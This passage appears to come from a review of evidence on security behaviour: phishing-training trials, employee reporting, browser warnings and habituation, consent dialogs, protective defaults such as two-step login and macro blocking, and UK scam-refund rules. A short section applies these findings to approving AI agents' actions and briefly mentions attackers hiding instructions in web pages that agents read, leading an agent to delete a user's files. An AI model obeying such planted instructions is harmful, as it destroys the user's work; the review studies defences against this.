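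One group saw a training page immediately after entering their credentials on the fake site. Another group received an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean mandatory training. The control group received no feedback. Among people who failed at least one test before the last, 7.9% of the control group failed all three, compared with 0.7% of those who saw the training page and 1.5% of those who received the warning email. The email worked about as well as the training page at preventing dangerous actions and somewhat better at preventing clicks.

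Lain and colleagues conclude that training works mainly as a periodic reminder. Their interviews with 25 employees fit this view, since almost none had read the page, and the few who had read it said they already knew its advice. However, the reminder always came with training material or a threat, so the trial can't isolate the reminder's effect. The differences also involve few people. The 7.9% who failed all three tests were ten employees, and the 0.7% was one employee.

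The reminder account would help reconcile the two Swiss-led trials. Staff received eight emails over 15 months in the earlier trial and three in about six weeks in the later one. If a test makes people more alert for only a few weeks, the longer trial would have missed most of the effect. An employer would then have to keep interrupting staff to maintain the benefit, which would use up some of the patience that Beautement, Sasse and Wonham compared to a budget.

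Changes to the programme made little difference. A training page sent the next morning worked as well as an immediate one. Delaying the page could avoid interrupting busy employees, who often said in interviews that they lacked time to read it. Offering a box of chocolates for reporting a simulated phishing email did not increase reporting or detection. Mandatory training did not significantly help people who had already failed twice, though there were too few of them to rule out a modest benefit.

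### From a promising poster to a null result

Early results from a trial at an American financial technology firm were more encouraging than later ones. *Does Phishing Training Work?* (Rozema and Davis, 2025), a poster on the trial, covered about 4,000 employees randomly assigned to no training, lectures, or lectures with an interactive exercise. The interactive group reported phishing emails 37% more often than the untrained group and 25% more often than the lecture group. The poster listed "Training has an impact!" as its first key finding and recommended interactive training, though the abstract called the effect modest.

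The full paper, *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025), covers 12,511 employees and found that training had no significant effect on clicking or reporting. The untrained group reported 8.9% of the simulated emails, the lecture group 9.5% and the interactive group 9.9%. The gain in reporting was about 11%, down from 37% in the poster, and could easily be due to chance. Trained employees clicked slightly more often than untrained ones, 10.5% against 9.8%.

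This trial is weaker evidence against training than its sample size suggests. The firm's compliance rules required most staff to take training, so the untrained group had only 462 people. By a rough calculation, the true effect of training could be anywhere from a drop of about 2 percentage points in the click rate to a rise of about 3.5. That range includes the 1.7-point benefit found in San Diego, so the two trials do not contradict each other.

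Lure difficulty had a clearer effect on click rates. Rozema and Davis rated each email on a scale from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that combines the number of visible warning signs in a message with how well it fits the recipient's work. Employees clicked on 7.0% of easy lures, 8.7% of medium ones and 15.0% of hard ones. Rozema and Davis point out that an organisation can get a low click rate by sending easy lures.

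### Why other studies look better

Many earlier studies found that training works, but they often taught and tested people in a laboratory, where volunteers read the material. Ho and colleagues cite one study in which trained participants spent 15 minutes on it, while most staff in San Diego closed the page in seconds. A test that asks people to pick out phishing emails also tells them to look for phishing emails, which removes much of the difficulty. People reading their email at work get no such instruction, and attacks are far rarer in an ordinary inbox than in most tests. Laboratory studies show that people can learn the warning signs, but they are poor evidence that people use them at work.

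Before-and-after figures from real workplaces usually lack an untrained group for comparison. If an employer sent the San Diego study's vacation policy lure in January and its password reset lure in December, the failure rate would fall from 30.8% to 1.8%, an apparent improvement of 94%, even if nobody had learned anything.

Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, make the best recent case of this kind. Over 2024, they sent more than 13,000 simulated phishing emails to about 1,300 employees of 20 European companies with the same owner. Anyone who clicked or gave away information had to complete a short course before returning to regular work. Unsafe actions fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter. Mandatory training may well have contributed, but the requirement applied to everyone, and the success rates of the 31 lures ranged from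 0% to 36%. The effect of training therefore can't be separated from the mix of lures in each month or from staff getting used to the tests.

Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of the employees who fell for one email did not fall for another, and they credit the feedback. But most employees who fell for one email would not have fallen for another even without feedback. If nobody learned anything and every employee had the study's average 5.1% chance of falling for each of ten emails, about 78% of those who fell at all would have fallen only once. Real employees differ in how easily they are fooled, which would lower that figure towards the observed 70%.

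Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, studied 17 simulated phishing campaigns sent to 19,341 staff of an American university between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for people who had not. The researchers estimate that 85–90% of this apparent persistence may reflect lasting differences between people, such as their jobs or computer skills, rather than an effect of clicking or of the training page. The remainder is a rise of between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points in the chance of clicking next time, after a click and the lesson that follows it.

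The study did not assign training at random, so its estimates depend on the statistical model. If the estimates are right, another lesson is unlikely to help the people who click most by much, and an employer might do better to add stronger technical protection to their accounts.

Randomised trials avoid most of these problems if they account for every participant. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends that phishing trials publish the flow diagram used in medicine, which shows how many people the researchers assigned, followed up and analysed. This count matters for the trial at the financial technology firm because Rozema and Davis analysed only the 12,511 people, of 14,051 recruited, who completed the whole protocol. Between 87% and 89% of each group completed it, so dropouts are unlikely to explain the result.

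### Employees as an alarm

A company does not need everyone to recognise an attack if a few people report it quickly. In the 15-month trial, Lain and colleagues gave employees a button in their email program for reporting suspicious messages. About 10% of the reports on a simulated email arrived within 5 minutes of delivery, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. They estimate that if a campaign reached 100 people, between 8 and 25 would report it, and one report would very likely arrive in the first 5 minutes.

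Employees' reports of suspicious emails were useful, and they continued at a steady rate throughout the 15 months. About 68% were accurate, or 79% counting reports of spam as correct. An automatic filter checked each report first, so the IT department judged only about 1.5 emails a day by hand, even though more than 21,000 people had the reporting button. In the last five months, reports of real attacks led to the detection of 252 large phishing campaigns totaling 28,830 emails.

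Employee reporting is the best evidence in these trials for relying on people. When one alert employee reports a message and the IT department removes the other copies, colleagues are protected without having to notice anything, so the report in effect gives them a protective default.

The first report has to come before the first click, though, and often it does not. Rozema and Davis compared the times of the first report and first click for 17 lures that drew both. The report came first for nine, usually by about half an hour. They conclude that an organisation would need an automatic response to make use of such a short lead. They found no reliable sign that training made reports arrive sooner.

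Reporting also depends on many people receiving the same attack. When an agent is about to delete its user's files, no colleague has a copy of the request to report. An early report could help if attackers hid the same instruction in a web page that many users' agents read, but someone would first have to notice what their agent had done.

### What can still be said for training

The best argument for training is that these trials measured only what one more lesson adds for people who have already had several. Every group in San Diego had to take the annual course, and the Swiss company had trained its staff for years. A workforce that had never heard of phishing might gain much more from its first lesson.

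Better formats might also help. In Hydari and colleagues' study, the extra risk after a click almost disappeared when the training page combined an appeal to emotion or to simple mental shortcuts with a prompt to report the email. But the university used both features only in its later campaigns, so other changes over time could explain some of the difference. Ho and colleagues leave open whether live, individual teaching would do better, and note that it would have to be affordable. A later section covers experience-based training that other researchers have tried with users of AI agents.

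Training may also help most against the most convincing emails. At the financial technology firm, its effect was about 9 points more favourable on hard lures than on easy ones, where it seemed to increase clicks. Rozema and Davis treat this pattern as marginal. It needs testing in a larger trial, because the untrained group would have included only about 170 people who received a hard lure.

That question matters more now that language models can write phishing emails. Much training teaches people to look for mistakes such as poor grammar, which AI-written emails need not contain. Rozema and Davis doubt that the NIST scale will remain a good guide to difficulty, and they leave open whether any training can prepare people for such messages. None of the randomised trials described here was designed to test AI-written lures. The closest evidence is that people clicked about twice as often on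 emails that fitted their work and had few warning signs, which a language model can easily write.

AI-written phishing could also make the reporting button less effective. The button works because thousands of employees receive nearly the same email. If an attacker has a model write a different message to each of them, a report of one may not help the IT department find the others.

Ho and colleagues suggest that technical measures may give employers a better return than training. One such measure is a password manager that fills in a password only on the correct website, though the user can still type it by hand on a fake one. Warnings at the top of suspicious emails also did more than training in the 15-month trial, cutting clicks by almost two-thirds.

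## Experiments on security warnings and consent dialogs

Warnings have an advantage over training because they appear when the danger does. That may be why the email warnings in the 15-month phishing trial did more than the training. There is more evidence from browsers, which have long warned people about fraudulent and insecure websites. Passive browser warnings let the user carry on, while active ones stop the task until the user makes a choice.

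### Warnings that interrupt

*You've Been Warned* (Egelman, Cranor and Hong, 2008) tested the two kinds of warning on 60 people who believed they were in a study of online shopping. Participants bought paper clips from Amazon and a cheap item from eBay with their own credit cards, and checked their email after each purchase. Alongside the real messages they found a fake one that threatened to cancel the order unless they followed a link to an imitation login page. The researchers had arranged for newer browsers to recognise the page as fraudulent.

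| Participant's browser | People | Read a warning in full | Thought they had seen the warning before | Gave details to a fake site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 2, active warning | 20 | 13 | 4 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer 7, active warning | 20 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer 7, passive warning | 10 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Older browser, no warning | 10 | – | – | 9 |

The passive warning was no more effective than no warning. It was a small box that could take five seconds to appear, and anyone already typing by then dismissed it by accident.

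The two active warnings also differed in effect, most likely because of familiarity. Internet Explorer's phishing warning looked much like its warning about expired certificates, a common and usually harmless fault. One user who ignored the phishing warning explained, "Oh, I always ignore those." People who recognised a warning were less likely to read it and more likely to ignore it. However, the groups were small, and participants used their usual browser, so differences between Firefox and Internet Explorer users may explain some of the gap.

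In a phishing study by Egelman and colleagues, two Internet Explorer users never read the warning. They closed the window and clicked the link in the email again, four or five times, until they decided that the websites weren't working. The researchers call this failing safely, because a person who doesn't understand the warning is still likely to end up doing the safe thing. Even among people who obeyed the warnings, 32% thought they would lose their orders, because they still believed that Amazon and eBay had sent the emails.

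Sunshine and colleagues (2009) got more discouraging results with active warnings about certificates, the digital documents that let a browser check a website's identity. A certificate warning can mean that someone is intercepting the connection, but often the site's owner has set it up badly. In their laboratory test, described in *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013), 100 people had to look up information on several websites. When a warning blocked their bank's website, 90% of people using Firefox 2 or Internet Explorer 7 clicked through it, as did 55% of those using Firefox 3. People were slightly less careful with a library website.

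Laboratory experiments probably overstate how readily people ignore security warnings. When Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. In an older study, 53% of all participants clicked through a bank's certificate warning, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did.

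### Warnings in ordinary use

Akhawe and Felt collected data on about 25.4 million real warnings in Firefox and Chrome, mostly in May and June 2013, to see what people do on their own computers. The table shows the share of warnings that people clicked through to reach the site, so a lower share means safer behavior.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware (the site may infect the computer) | 7.2% | 23.2% |
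| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

These figures are the best evidence against the belief that everyone ignores warnings. People heeded most warnings of every type except Chrome's certificate warning.

Accuracy probably explains part of the difference between warning types. Both browsers base their malware and phishing warnings on a Google-maintained list that is almost never wrong, but certificate warnings are often false alarms. Earlier researchers found that a fifth of the thousand most popular secure sites triggered one because of a configuration mistake.

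The gap between Chrome's and Firefox's click-through rates on certificate warnings comes partly from which warnings were counted. By default, Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who turns back from one site with a certificate error and clicks through to another nine times. The same behaviour would produce a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also gave users no way past certificate errors on some sites with important private data, including Google, PayPal and Twitter. Such blocks made up 20% of Chrome's certificate warnings and 1% of Firefox's, and the click-through rates exclude them. If Chrome users would have heeded all of those warnings, the blocks could account for up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

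Users gave mixed signs of paying attention. Nearly half of those who clicked through Chrome's certificate warning did so within 1.5 seconds, and people opened the "Help me understand" explanation on only 1.6% of warnings. They clicked through the most common error 82% of the time, compared with 57% for expired certificates, and did so faster. Both differences are consistent with repetition reducing attention, but the gap in rates also suggests that some people read the text. In Firefox, about a fifth of the people who reached the final confirmation dialog unticked the option to trust the site permanently.

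Technical skill did not reliably make people more careful. On Firefox's phishing warning, 34.8% of Linux users clicked through, compared with 8.9% of Windows users, although running Linux gives no protection against phishing. On Chrome's malware warning, Linux users clicked through less often than Windows users. Akhawe and Felt had data only from people who had agreed to share it, and could not see why anyone left a page.

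When a legitimate page loaded content, such as an advertisement, from a malicious site, Chrome replaced the whole page with a warning. Firefox blocked only the malicious content and showed the rest of the page, so its users had no decision to make. Chrome's click-through rate for malware warnings ranged from 11% to 25% depending on the week, while Firefox's hardly changed. Akhawe and Felt suspect that Chrome users did not believe warnings about sites they trusted.

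### How people stop seeing a warning

In brain scans, Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2014) found that activity in the visual areas falls sharply when a person sees the same warning again. Activity also falls for repeated images of ordinary software, but less steeply. They conclude that habituation comes from how the brain works, not from laziness. A follow-up, *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015), found a steep drop after only the second exposure.

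*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard explanation of why people respond less to repeated warnings. The brain forms a model of a warning when a person first sees it, automatically compares later warnings with that model, and responds less when they match. The theory predicts that attention recovers after a rest, as the model fades, and that a warning whose appearance changes holds attention for longer.

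They tested both predictions over a five-day working week, using brain scans and eye tracking. Eye tracking helps because people's eyes stop at fewer points on an image they remember. Attention partly recovered overnight but still fell over the week. Some participants saw warnings that varied by adding a symbol, turning the background red, jiggling or zooming in, and these held attention better.

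A brain scan can show whether someone is processing a picture, but not whether they will make a good decision. The same researchers therefore ran a three-week field experiment in which people saw permission warnings while installing apps on their own mobile devices. By the end, people heeded the ordinary warnings much less. Those who saw warnings that changed in appearance also became less careful, but more slowly, and still heeded them at a high rate after three weeks. The experiment can't show whether changing warnings would still work after a year.

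Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested whether people habituated to a dialog notice when it changes. In a 2013 experiment, which Vance and colleagues summarise, online workers dismissed the same dialog many times in quick succession before its text changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. In a follow-up the next year, showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed immediately to about a third.

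### Screens that people accept unread

People can also carry a habit over from one kind of screen to another. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) tested twelve versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite wording and buttons that stressed a free choice made people less likely to consent. People consented more often the more the dialog looked like the licence agreements that many programs require users to accept before installation. Böhme and Köpsell infer that years of such agreements had taught people to accept without thinking. These users had chosen a privacy tool, so they presumably cared about privacy more than most people.

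Android's early permission screen had a similar problem. After the user pressed "Download", it listed every permission the app requested, such as reading contacts or sending text messages, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users. Then, without mentioning security, they watched 25 others install apps on their own phones. In both studies, about 17% looked at the permissions. Of the 24 people in the second study who had installed apps before, 10 knew about the list but skipped it, and 10 had never noticed it. About 90% of apps showed such a list, and three participants said they used to read it but had stopped.

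Few people understood the list either. Survey respondents answered three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allow, and 8 of 302 got all three right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong one, and about half of the answers included at least one correct option. Some of the labels were misleading. The permission to place phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money", and about a third of respondents thought that it let the app charge their credit card. The researchers themselves had assumed that access to the photo library was restricted, and later discovered that any app could view or edit it.

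Five of the 25 people in the second study could describe a time when the permissions on the screen had made them cancel an installation. Felt and colleagues suggest that these users could protect others by writing reviews, because almost everyone in that study read reviews before installing. This resembles the reporting button in the phishing trial, which let a few alert employees protect the rest.

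### Making the safe choice easy

Google's designers later tried to improve both users' understanding and their behaviour. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) rewrote Chrome's certificate warning in short, plain sentences. They also made the safe option a bright blue button and hid the link to continue behind the word "Advanced", an approach they call opinionated design.

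To separate the effects of new text and a new layout, researchers randomly assigned users of Chrome's test versions to different certificate warnings. Users heeded 30.9% of warnings with the original text and layout, 32.1% with the new text in the old layout, and 58.3% with the new text and layout. After the new warning became standard, the share heeded by ordinary users rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% a few months later. Novelty alone is therefore unlikely to explain the increase, though most users saw at most one certificate warning a month and so had little chance to tire of it.

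The new text barely improved understanding. In one of several online surveys, people were asked whether ignoring the warning might lead to malware or let a hacker read their email. The correct answer, the hacker, was chosen by 49% of people who read the new text and 38% of those who read the old. Random guessing would have produced 50%. With either text, most people also overestimated how much of their data was at risk.

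The redesign made people more cautious, but there was no sign that it made them better at telling attacks from false alarms. The researchers couldn't tell which warnings were genuine. If people responded the same way to real attacks and false alarms, the share of real attacks that users let through fell from about 69% to 42% in the experiment, while the share of harmless sites they turned away from rose from about 31% to 58%. That is a good trade if attacks are serious and leaving a page is only a minor inconvenience. Much like a default, the design steers hurried people to safety but lets determined ones continue.

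*Designing Consent* (Lin, 2026) reports an experiment in which web users in the United States installed a browser extension that showed them different versions of cookie banners, the notices that ask permission to track visitors, during a week of ordinary browsing. When every option was equally easy to choose, 61% accepted all cookies. Hiding the "reject" option behind an extra click reduced rejections by 9.4 percentage points, and by 17.8 points on websites that Lin asked participants to visit. Changing the order or colour of the options had little effect. Chrome's new warning both hid the unsafe link and coloured the safe button, and Lin's results suggest that hiding the link had the larger effect.

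Earlier evidence on whether extra steps help is mixed. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues found that small obstacles in installation dialogs led people to make better decisions. Felt and colleagues cite increases in compliance of 2–15% from such obstacles, which they attribute partly to the extra click making people look at the warning for longer. But Akhawe and Felt found that about 85% of the people who opened Firefox's final confirmation box went ahead, and that Chrome's two-click malware warning stopped fewer people than Firefox's one-click version. They suggest that people decide once, and that further clicks seldom change their minds. If so, an obstacle would work best before the decision, by making the unsafe option harder to find. But some of Sunshine's participants found Firefox 3's warning so complicated that they asked to switch browsers.

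When participants in Lin's study browsed normally, closing the cookie banner was their second most common response. About 52% of participants thought that closing it meant rejecting cookies, but most American websites treat it as acceptance. A protective default therefore has to cover users who dismiss the question as well as those who answer it.

### Which findings apply to AI agents

The findings on frequency should carry over to agents, and may understate the problem. Chrome's users rarely saw more than one certificate warning a month, while an agent that asks before every command can produce several prompts a minute. Bravo-Lillo's online workers, who dismissed dialogs one after another, are closer to an agent's users. Lin's experiment is a partial exception, because the half of participants who saw a banner at most every 10 minutes did not make significantly different choices from the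 half who saw one at most every hour. However, most people already know what they think of cookies and can answer without reading, while someone approving an agent's commands has to judge each one.

The advantage of interruption should carry over as well, since a confirmation prompt fails safely when nobody answers it. But checking takes time, which Lin measured for cookie banners. Participants spent about 7.3 seconds on a plain banner, and an extra click increased that by more than half. If every site showed a banner, a typical user visiting 54 sites a week would lose about $4 worth of time weekly. At the same pace, an agent that asked for approval 50 times each working day would take up about half an hour a week, and reading a command properly takes longer than answering a question about cookies. Lin calculates that a single choice in the browser's settings would leave users about $3.70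 a week better off than even the best banners. The dollar figures value users' time at their hourly wage, but the comparison favours deciding once when a person would nearly always give the same answer.

The low click-through rates for phishing and malware warnings are less likely to carry over to AI agents' prompts. Browsers show those warnings only for sites on a list of dangerous ones. An ordinary confirmation prompt appears for certain types of action, such as deleting a file, whether or not anything is wrong. It is therefore more like Android's permission screen, which appeared for nearly every app and which about one user in six read. A prompt from an automated reviewer that is usually right is closer to a phishing warning, so people might take it more seriously.

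Even an attentive user may find nothing wrong in an agent's request. In Egelman, Cranor and Hong's experiment, 11 of the 20 Firefox users responded to the warning by checking the web address or the email, where the evidence of fraud was easy to see. Four Internet Explorer users looked at the same kind of evidence and still decided that the site was genuine. An agent's command to delete a folder looks the same whether the folder holds rubbish or the only copy of someone's work. The user has to open the folder to find out, and a brighter or jiggling prompt does not make that easier.

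Users also give up more when they make the safe choice with an agent. Someone who leaves a phishing page loses nothing of value, but someone who denies an agent's request may be stopping work they asked for. A prominent "deny" button would suit actions users almost never want, but for routine actions it would mostly stop useful work, and users would soon learn to look for the other button.

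## What happened when protective settings were switched on for everyone

Chrome's redesigned certificate warning made more people turn back, but each person still had to decide at each warning. Google and Microsoft have since switched protections on for millions of people who had not asked for them. The results come from real accounts and real criminals, but they are harder to interpret than those of a randomised trial.

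As with before-and-after figures on phishing training, there is usually no comparison group. If break-ins fall after a company turns on a new protection, the cause may be that criminals moved to other targets that year, or that the company improved its spam filter in the same month. The company also usually counts the break-ins itself and decides which figures to publish.

### A second step at login

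Two-step verification requires a second proof of identity, such as a tap on a phone, so a stolen password alone is not enough to get into an account. Google had encouraged people to turn it on for years before it began enrolling them automatically in 2021, starting with accounts that already had suitable backup details. It planned to enrol 150 million accounts that year (Fortune, 2021). Ordinary users could switch it off again, but YouTube creators had to turn it on by 1 November to access their channels.

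Kim (2022), in *Making you safer with 2SV*, announced that Google had enrolled more than 150 million people in two-step verification and seen a 50% decrease in compromised accounts "among those users". That wording suggests that Google compared the same accounts before and after enrollment, but 9to5Google described the decrease as "compared to those not enrolled". If Google compared the same accounts over time, a general fall in attacks could explain part of the drop. If it compared enrolled accounts with the rest, the enrolled ones may have been safer to begin with, since their owners had kept their backup details up to date. Google published no method and, as Engadget's *Google says default 2FA cut account breaches in half* noted, did not disclose the number of compromised accounts.

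Microsoft's figures show more clearly how much a default affects whether people use a protective setting. According to Miller (2025), an analyst who covers the company, fewer than 2% of monthly active users had multifactor authentication (a login with two or more proofs of identity) when Microsoft first offered it to all its office customers. In October 2019 Microsoft began switching on "security defaults", which include multifactor login, for every new customer organisation. Microsoft reports that 94% of 20 million customers on free plans have kept them. The first figure counts users and the second counts organisations, but that difference cannot explain such a wide gap.

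It is less certain whether the setting reduced break-ins. Weinert (2022), in *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World*, reported that the 30 million organisations with security defaults suffered 80% less compromise than Microsoft's customers overall. The overall figure includes those same organisations, so the gap between them and the rest must be wider than 80%. However, the protected organisations were mostly new customers with fewer old programs that attackers could exploit, which may explain part of the gap. On the other hand, Weinert, who directed identity security at Microsoft, says that organisations without security staff suffer the most break-ins, and security defaults were meant for them. That would make the comparison understate the benefit.

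Weinert also reported that more than 99.9% of hacked accounts lacked multifactor login. Because most accounts lacked it, hacked or not, this does not mean that multifactor login prevents 99.9% of break-ins. If 2% of accounts had it and they made up 0.1% of the hacked ones, their risk was about 95% lower than everyone else's. If 20% had it, their risk was about 99.6% lower. Both reductions are large, but people who turn on a protection voluntarily are probably careful in other ways too, which may explain part of the difference.

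In 2022 Microsoft extended the defaults to older organisations that had never changed their security settings, adding about 60 million accounts. Administrators could accept at once, delay for up to 14 days or opt out. Microsoft has since made multifactor login mandatory for all users of Azure, its cloud service, so administrators there can no longer opt out of it.

Attackers responded by targeting the person who completes the second step. Some built fake login pages that pass the password and the code to the real site while the victim types them. In July 2022 Microsoft described such a campaign, which had targeted more than 10,000 organisations since September 2021. Other attackers who already had a password sent repeated approval requests to the owner's phone. An attacker entered Uber's systems this way in September 2022, after a contractor who had ignored or refused several requests accepted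 one.

In the Uber case, the attacker deliberately caused approval fatigue. Microsoft responded to this kind of attack with another default. Since May 2023, its phone app has required users to type in a number shown on the login screen, which a person who is not logging in does not have. A reflexive tap no longer opens the account, though an attacker can still phone the user and read the number out.

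### Blocking macros in Office files

Criminals could easily use macros in Office documents to get malicious software into companies. Office displayed a warning bar when a document contained macros, but users could enable them by clicking a button on the bar. Microsoft concluded that users were "unknowingly" letting attackers in, according to BetaNews' *Microsoft will disable Office VBA macros by default to block malware*.

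In 2022 Microsoft removed the button that let users run macros in Office files from the internet. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* explains that Windows attaches a hidden label, the Mark of the Web, to files that arrive from outside, and Office now refuses to run macros in files with that label. Users can still tick "Unblock" in the file's properties, unless their employer has blocked that route. Administrators can exempt a folder, a website or a software publisher. Like Lin's cookie banners, the new design works by making the risky option harder to reach.

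Blocking macros from the web by default inconvenienced many legitimate users, since businesses send each other spreadsheets that depend on macros. Windows Central's *Microsoft Office will block macros from the web by default* reported that Microsoft began a preview in April 2022, withdrew the change from its main release after complaints, and restarted it on 27 July. The business version with the slowest updates received it in January 2023. The change never covered Office on Macs.

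The best figures on attackers' response come from Proofpoint, a security company that scans its customers' email. Proofpoint found that criminals' use of macro attachments fell by about two-thirds between October 2021 and June 2022. Most of that fall cannot be the direct effect of the block, because the restart came later, on 27 July. Microsoft had announced its plan in February, and criminals apparently began to change methods before they had to. Over the same months, campaigns using disk images, compressed archives and Windows shortcut files rose by nearly 175%.

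Disk images were useful to criminals because Windows can attach the Mark of the Web label only to files on a disk in its own standard format, so a document inside a disk image did not carry the label even if the image did. Microsoft closed this gap in November 2022. Criminals then turned to OneNote notebooks with scripts hidden under fake buttons, and in 2023 Microsoft blocked risky attachments in OneNote too.

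Attackers' switch away from macros is good evidence that the block made macros less useful to them, but weak evidence that fewer people were infected, because Proofpoint counted the methods in use and not the victims. The episode also shows that a default protects against one method at a time, so its designer has to keep extending it.

### Asking before an unencrypted page

Chrome's newest default asks the user before making an insecure HTTP connection. Unlike HTTPS, the older HTTP protocol sends pages unencrypted, so anyone controlling the network in between can read or alter them. Chrome used to load HTTP pages and only label them "Not Secure" in the address bar. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that users often missed the label, which appeared only after their data had been exposed. It could not appear at all when a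 page immediately forwarded the user elsewhere.

Since 2022, Chrome users had been able to turn on a setting that asks permission before connecting to an insecure website. On 21 October 2026, Google announced that this setting was now on by default for everyone, as it had planned a year earlier. Users can click through each warning, and they can also switch the setting off (Oberoi, 2026, *Google Chrome is done warning you about insecure websites after the fact*).

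Google waited until warnings would be rare before making Chrome ask users for permission to open sites without HTTPS. Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025), in *HTTPS by default*, report that the share of pages loaded over HTTPS rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020 and then levelled off. Warning about every remaining page would still have interrupted people often, so Chrome doesn't ask users again about sites they visit regularly. It also exempts private addresses, such as a home router's settings page, which an attacker can tamper with only from the same local network. In a trial on a small share of users, the median user saw less than one warning a week. Since the launch, nearly 95% of desktop users have seen no warnings in a given week, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt*.

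These figures measure how often the warning interrupts people. Google has not published how many people turn back or how many attacks the warning stops, and a few weeks is too short to see how attackers respond. Users rarely see the warning, but it is hard to judge well when they do, because most sites that trigger it are probably just out of date. The warning also does not protect against fraudulent sites that use HTTPS, since anyone who runs a public site can get the necessary certificate free.

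The default may do more good through its effect on website owners. Before the change, Google contacted the companies responsible for the most HTTP traffic and found that many used it only to forward visitors to an encrypted page. Switching fully to HTTPS was not especially hard, but they had not got round to it. Warning every new visitor gives those companies a reason to switch, and once a site does, its visitors no longer have to decide whether to continue.

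### When the factory setting is the weakness

A bad default can also do widespread harm. For years manufacturers shipped cameras, routers and video recorders with the same username and password on every unit, such as "admin" for both. In 2016 a program called Mirai searched the internet for devices that accepted remote logins and tried a list of about 60 such pairs. It took over several hundred thousand devices, which its operators used to flood their targets with traffic. On 21 October 2016 one such attack, on Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites by name, made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites hard to reach for hours.

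Vigilance offered little protection against Mirai. An infected camera kept working, so its owner had no sign that anything was wrong. Some devices had passwords built into their software that owners could not change. Because most of the harm fell on strangers, an owner who weighed the trouble of changing a password against their own likely loss, as in Herley's calculation, would reasonably have left it unchanged.

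Some governments have made manufacturers, rather than users, responsible for secure default settings. Since January 2020, California has required manufacturers to give each connected device a unique password or make the owner set a new one before first use, if people can log in to the device from outside its local network. Britain banned universal default passwords on consumer devices in April 2024, with fines of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, generally requires products with digital elements to ship with secure default settings.

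Such laws cover new products but not the old cameras still in people's homes. They also block only one kind of attack, password guessing. Mirai's author published its code in 2016, and criminals who adapted it added attacks on software flaws, which work regardless of the password.

### Making payment firms pay for scams

Login checks can't stop what British regulators call authorised push payment fraud, a scam in which the real customer logs in and sends money to a criminal. Until recently, victims' protection depended heavily on their own caution and on whether their bank had joined a voluntary refund scheme. In 2023, members of the scheme returned 68% of the money their customers lost and other firms returned 17%, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026).

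Since October 2024, the Payment Systems Regulator has required payment firms to refund victims of scams carried out by domestic bank transfer. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally, up to £85,000 per claim. Firms cannot opt out, though they may deduct up to £100 and refuse customers who were not careful enough, unless the customer was vulnerable. The scheme excludes card payments, international transfers and payments to cryptocurrency exchanges.

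The rule gives payment firms a financial reason to block scams, though it does not itself block any payment. It also gives this reason to firms that receive the stolen money, which had generally paid nothing before. Firms told Frontier Economics that they had added payment holds, customer warnings and checks on incoming money, and that the rule had prompted or hastened many of these steps.

Two counts of scam losses give opposite answers about what followed.

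| | Frontier Economics, for the regulator | UK Finance, the banks' trade association |
|---|---|---|
| Date used for each scam | When the customer paid | When the firm closed the claim |
| Payments covered | Mainly domestic transfers by consumers | Also international and business payments |
| Comparison | First year of the rule against 2023 | 2025 against 2024 |
| Change in losses | Down about 21% (£73 million a year) | Up 19%, to £576.4 million |

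The payment date is the better basis for judging the rule, because many claims closed in 2025 were for scams that happened before it began. But UK Finance (2026) objects that counting by payment date misses scams that victims discover late, such as romance and investment fraud. For a fair comparison, Frontier Economics counted only scams reported within six months, so its figures don't show whether scams discovered later also fell.

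Late discovery is a weaker explanation for the latest figures. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, scam losses rose 22% to £316 million and cases rose 25% to 138,345. About 69% of the cases were purchase scams, in which people pay for goods that never arrive, and buyers usually notice fairly soon. Criminals may have moved to payments outside the scheme, which UK Finance also counts, or the first year's improvement may have been temporary. Frontier Economics' data showed the number of scam payments rising again in spring and summer 2025, mostly in small amounts.

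The rule applied to every firm at once, so there is no unaffected group to compare them with. Frontier Economics instead looks at how the results varied across firms. The five firms that had received the most scam money, relative to their total payments, cut that rate by between 52% and 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut it by at most 23%. This is what one would expect if the rule worked, since the firms with the highest rates had the most to lose. But a firm's rate can be high partly because of an unusually bad period, and it would then tend to fall even without the rule.

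Some fraud probably moved to international payments, where scam losses from personal accounts rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Frontier Economics puts the rule's yearly benefit at £73 million and firms' extra costs at £44–56 million, a net gain of £17–29 million. Adding an estimated £18 million for scams not yet reported and subtracting the whole £39 million rise in international scams gives a result between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. Frontier still thinks the true result is positive, because scams would probably have grown without the rule.

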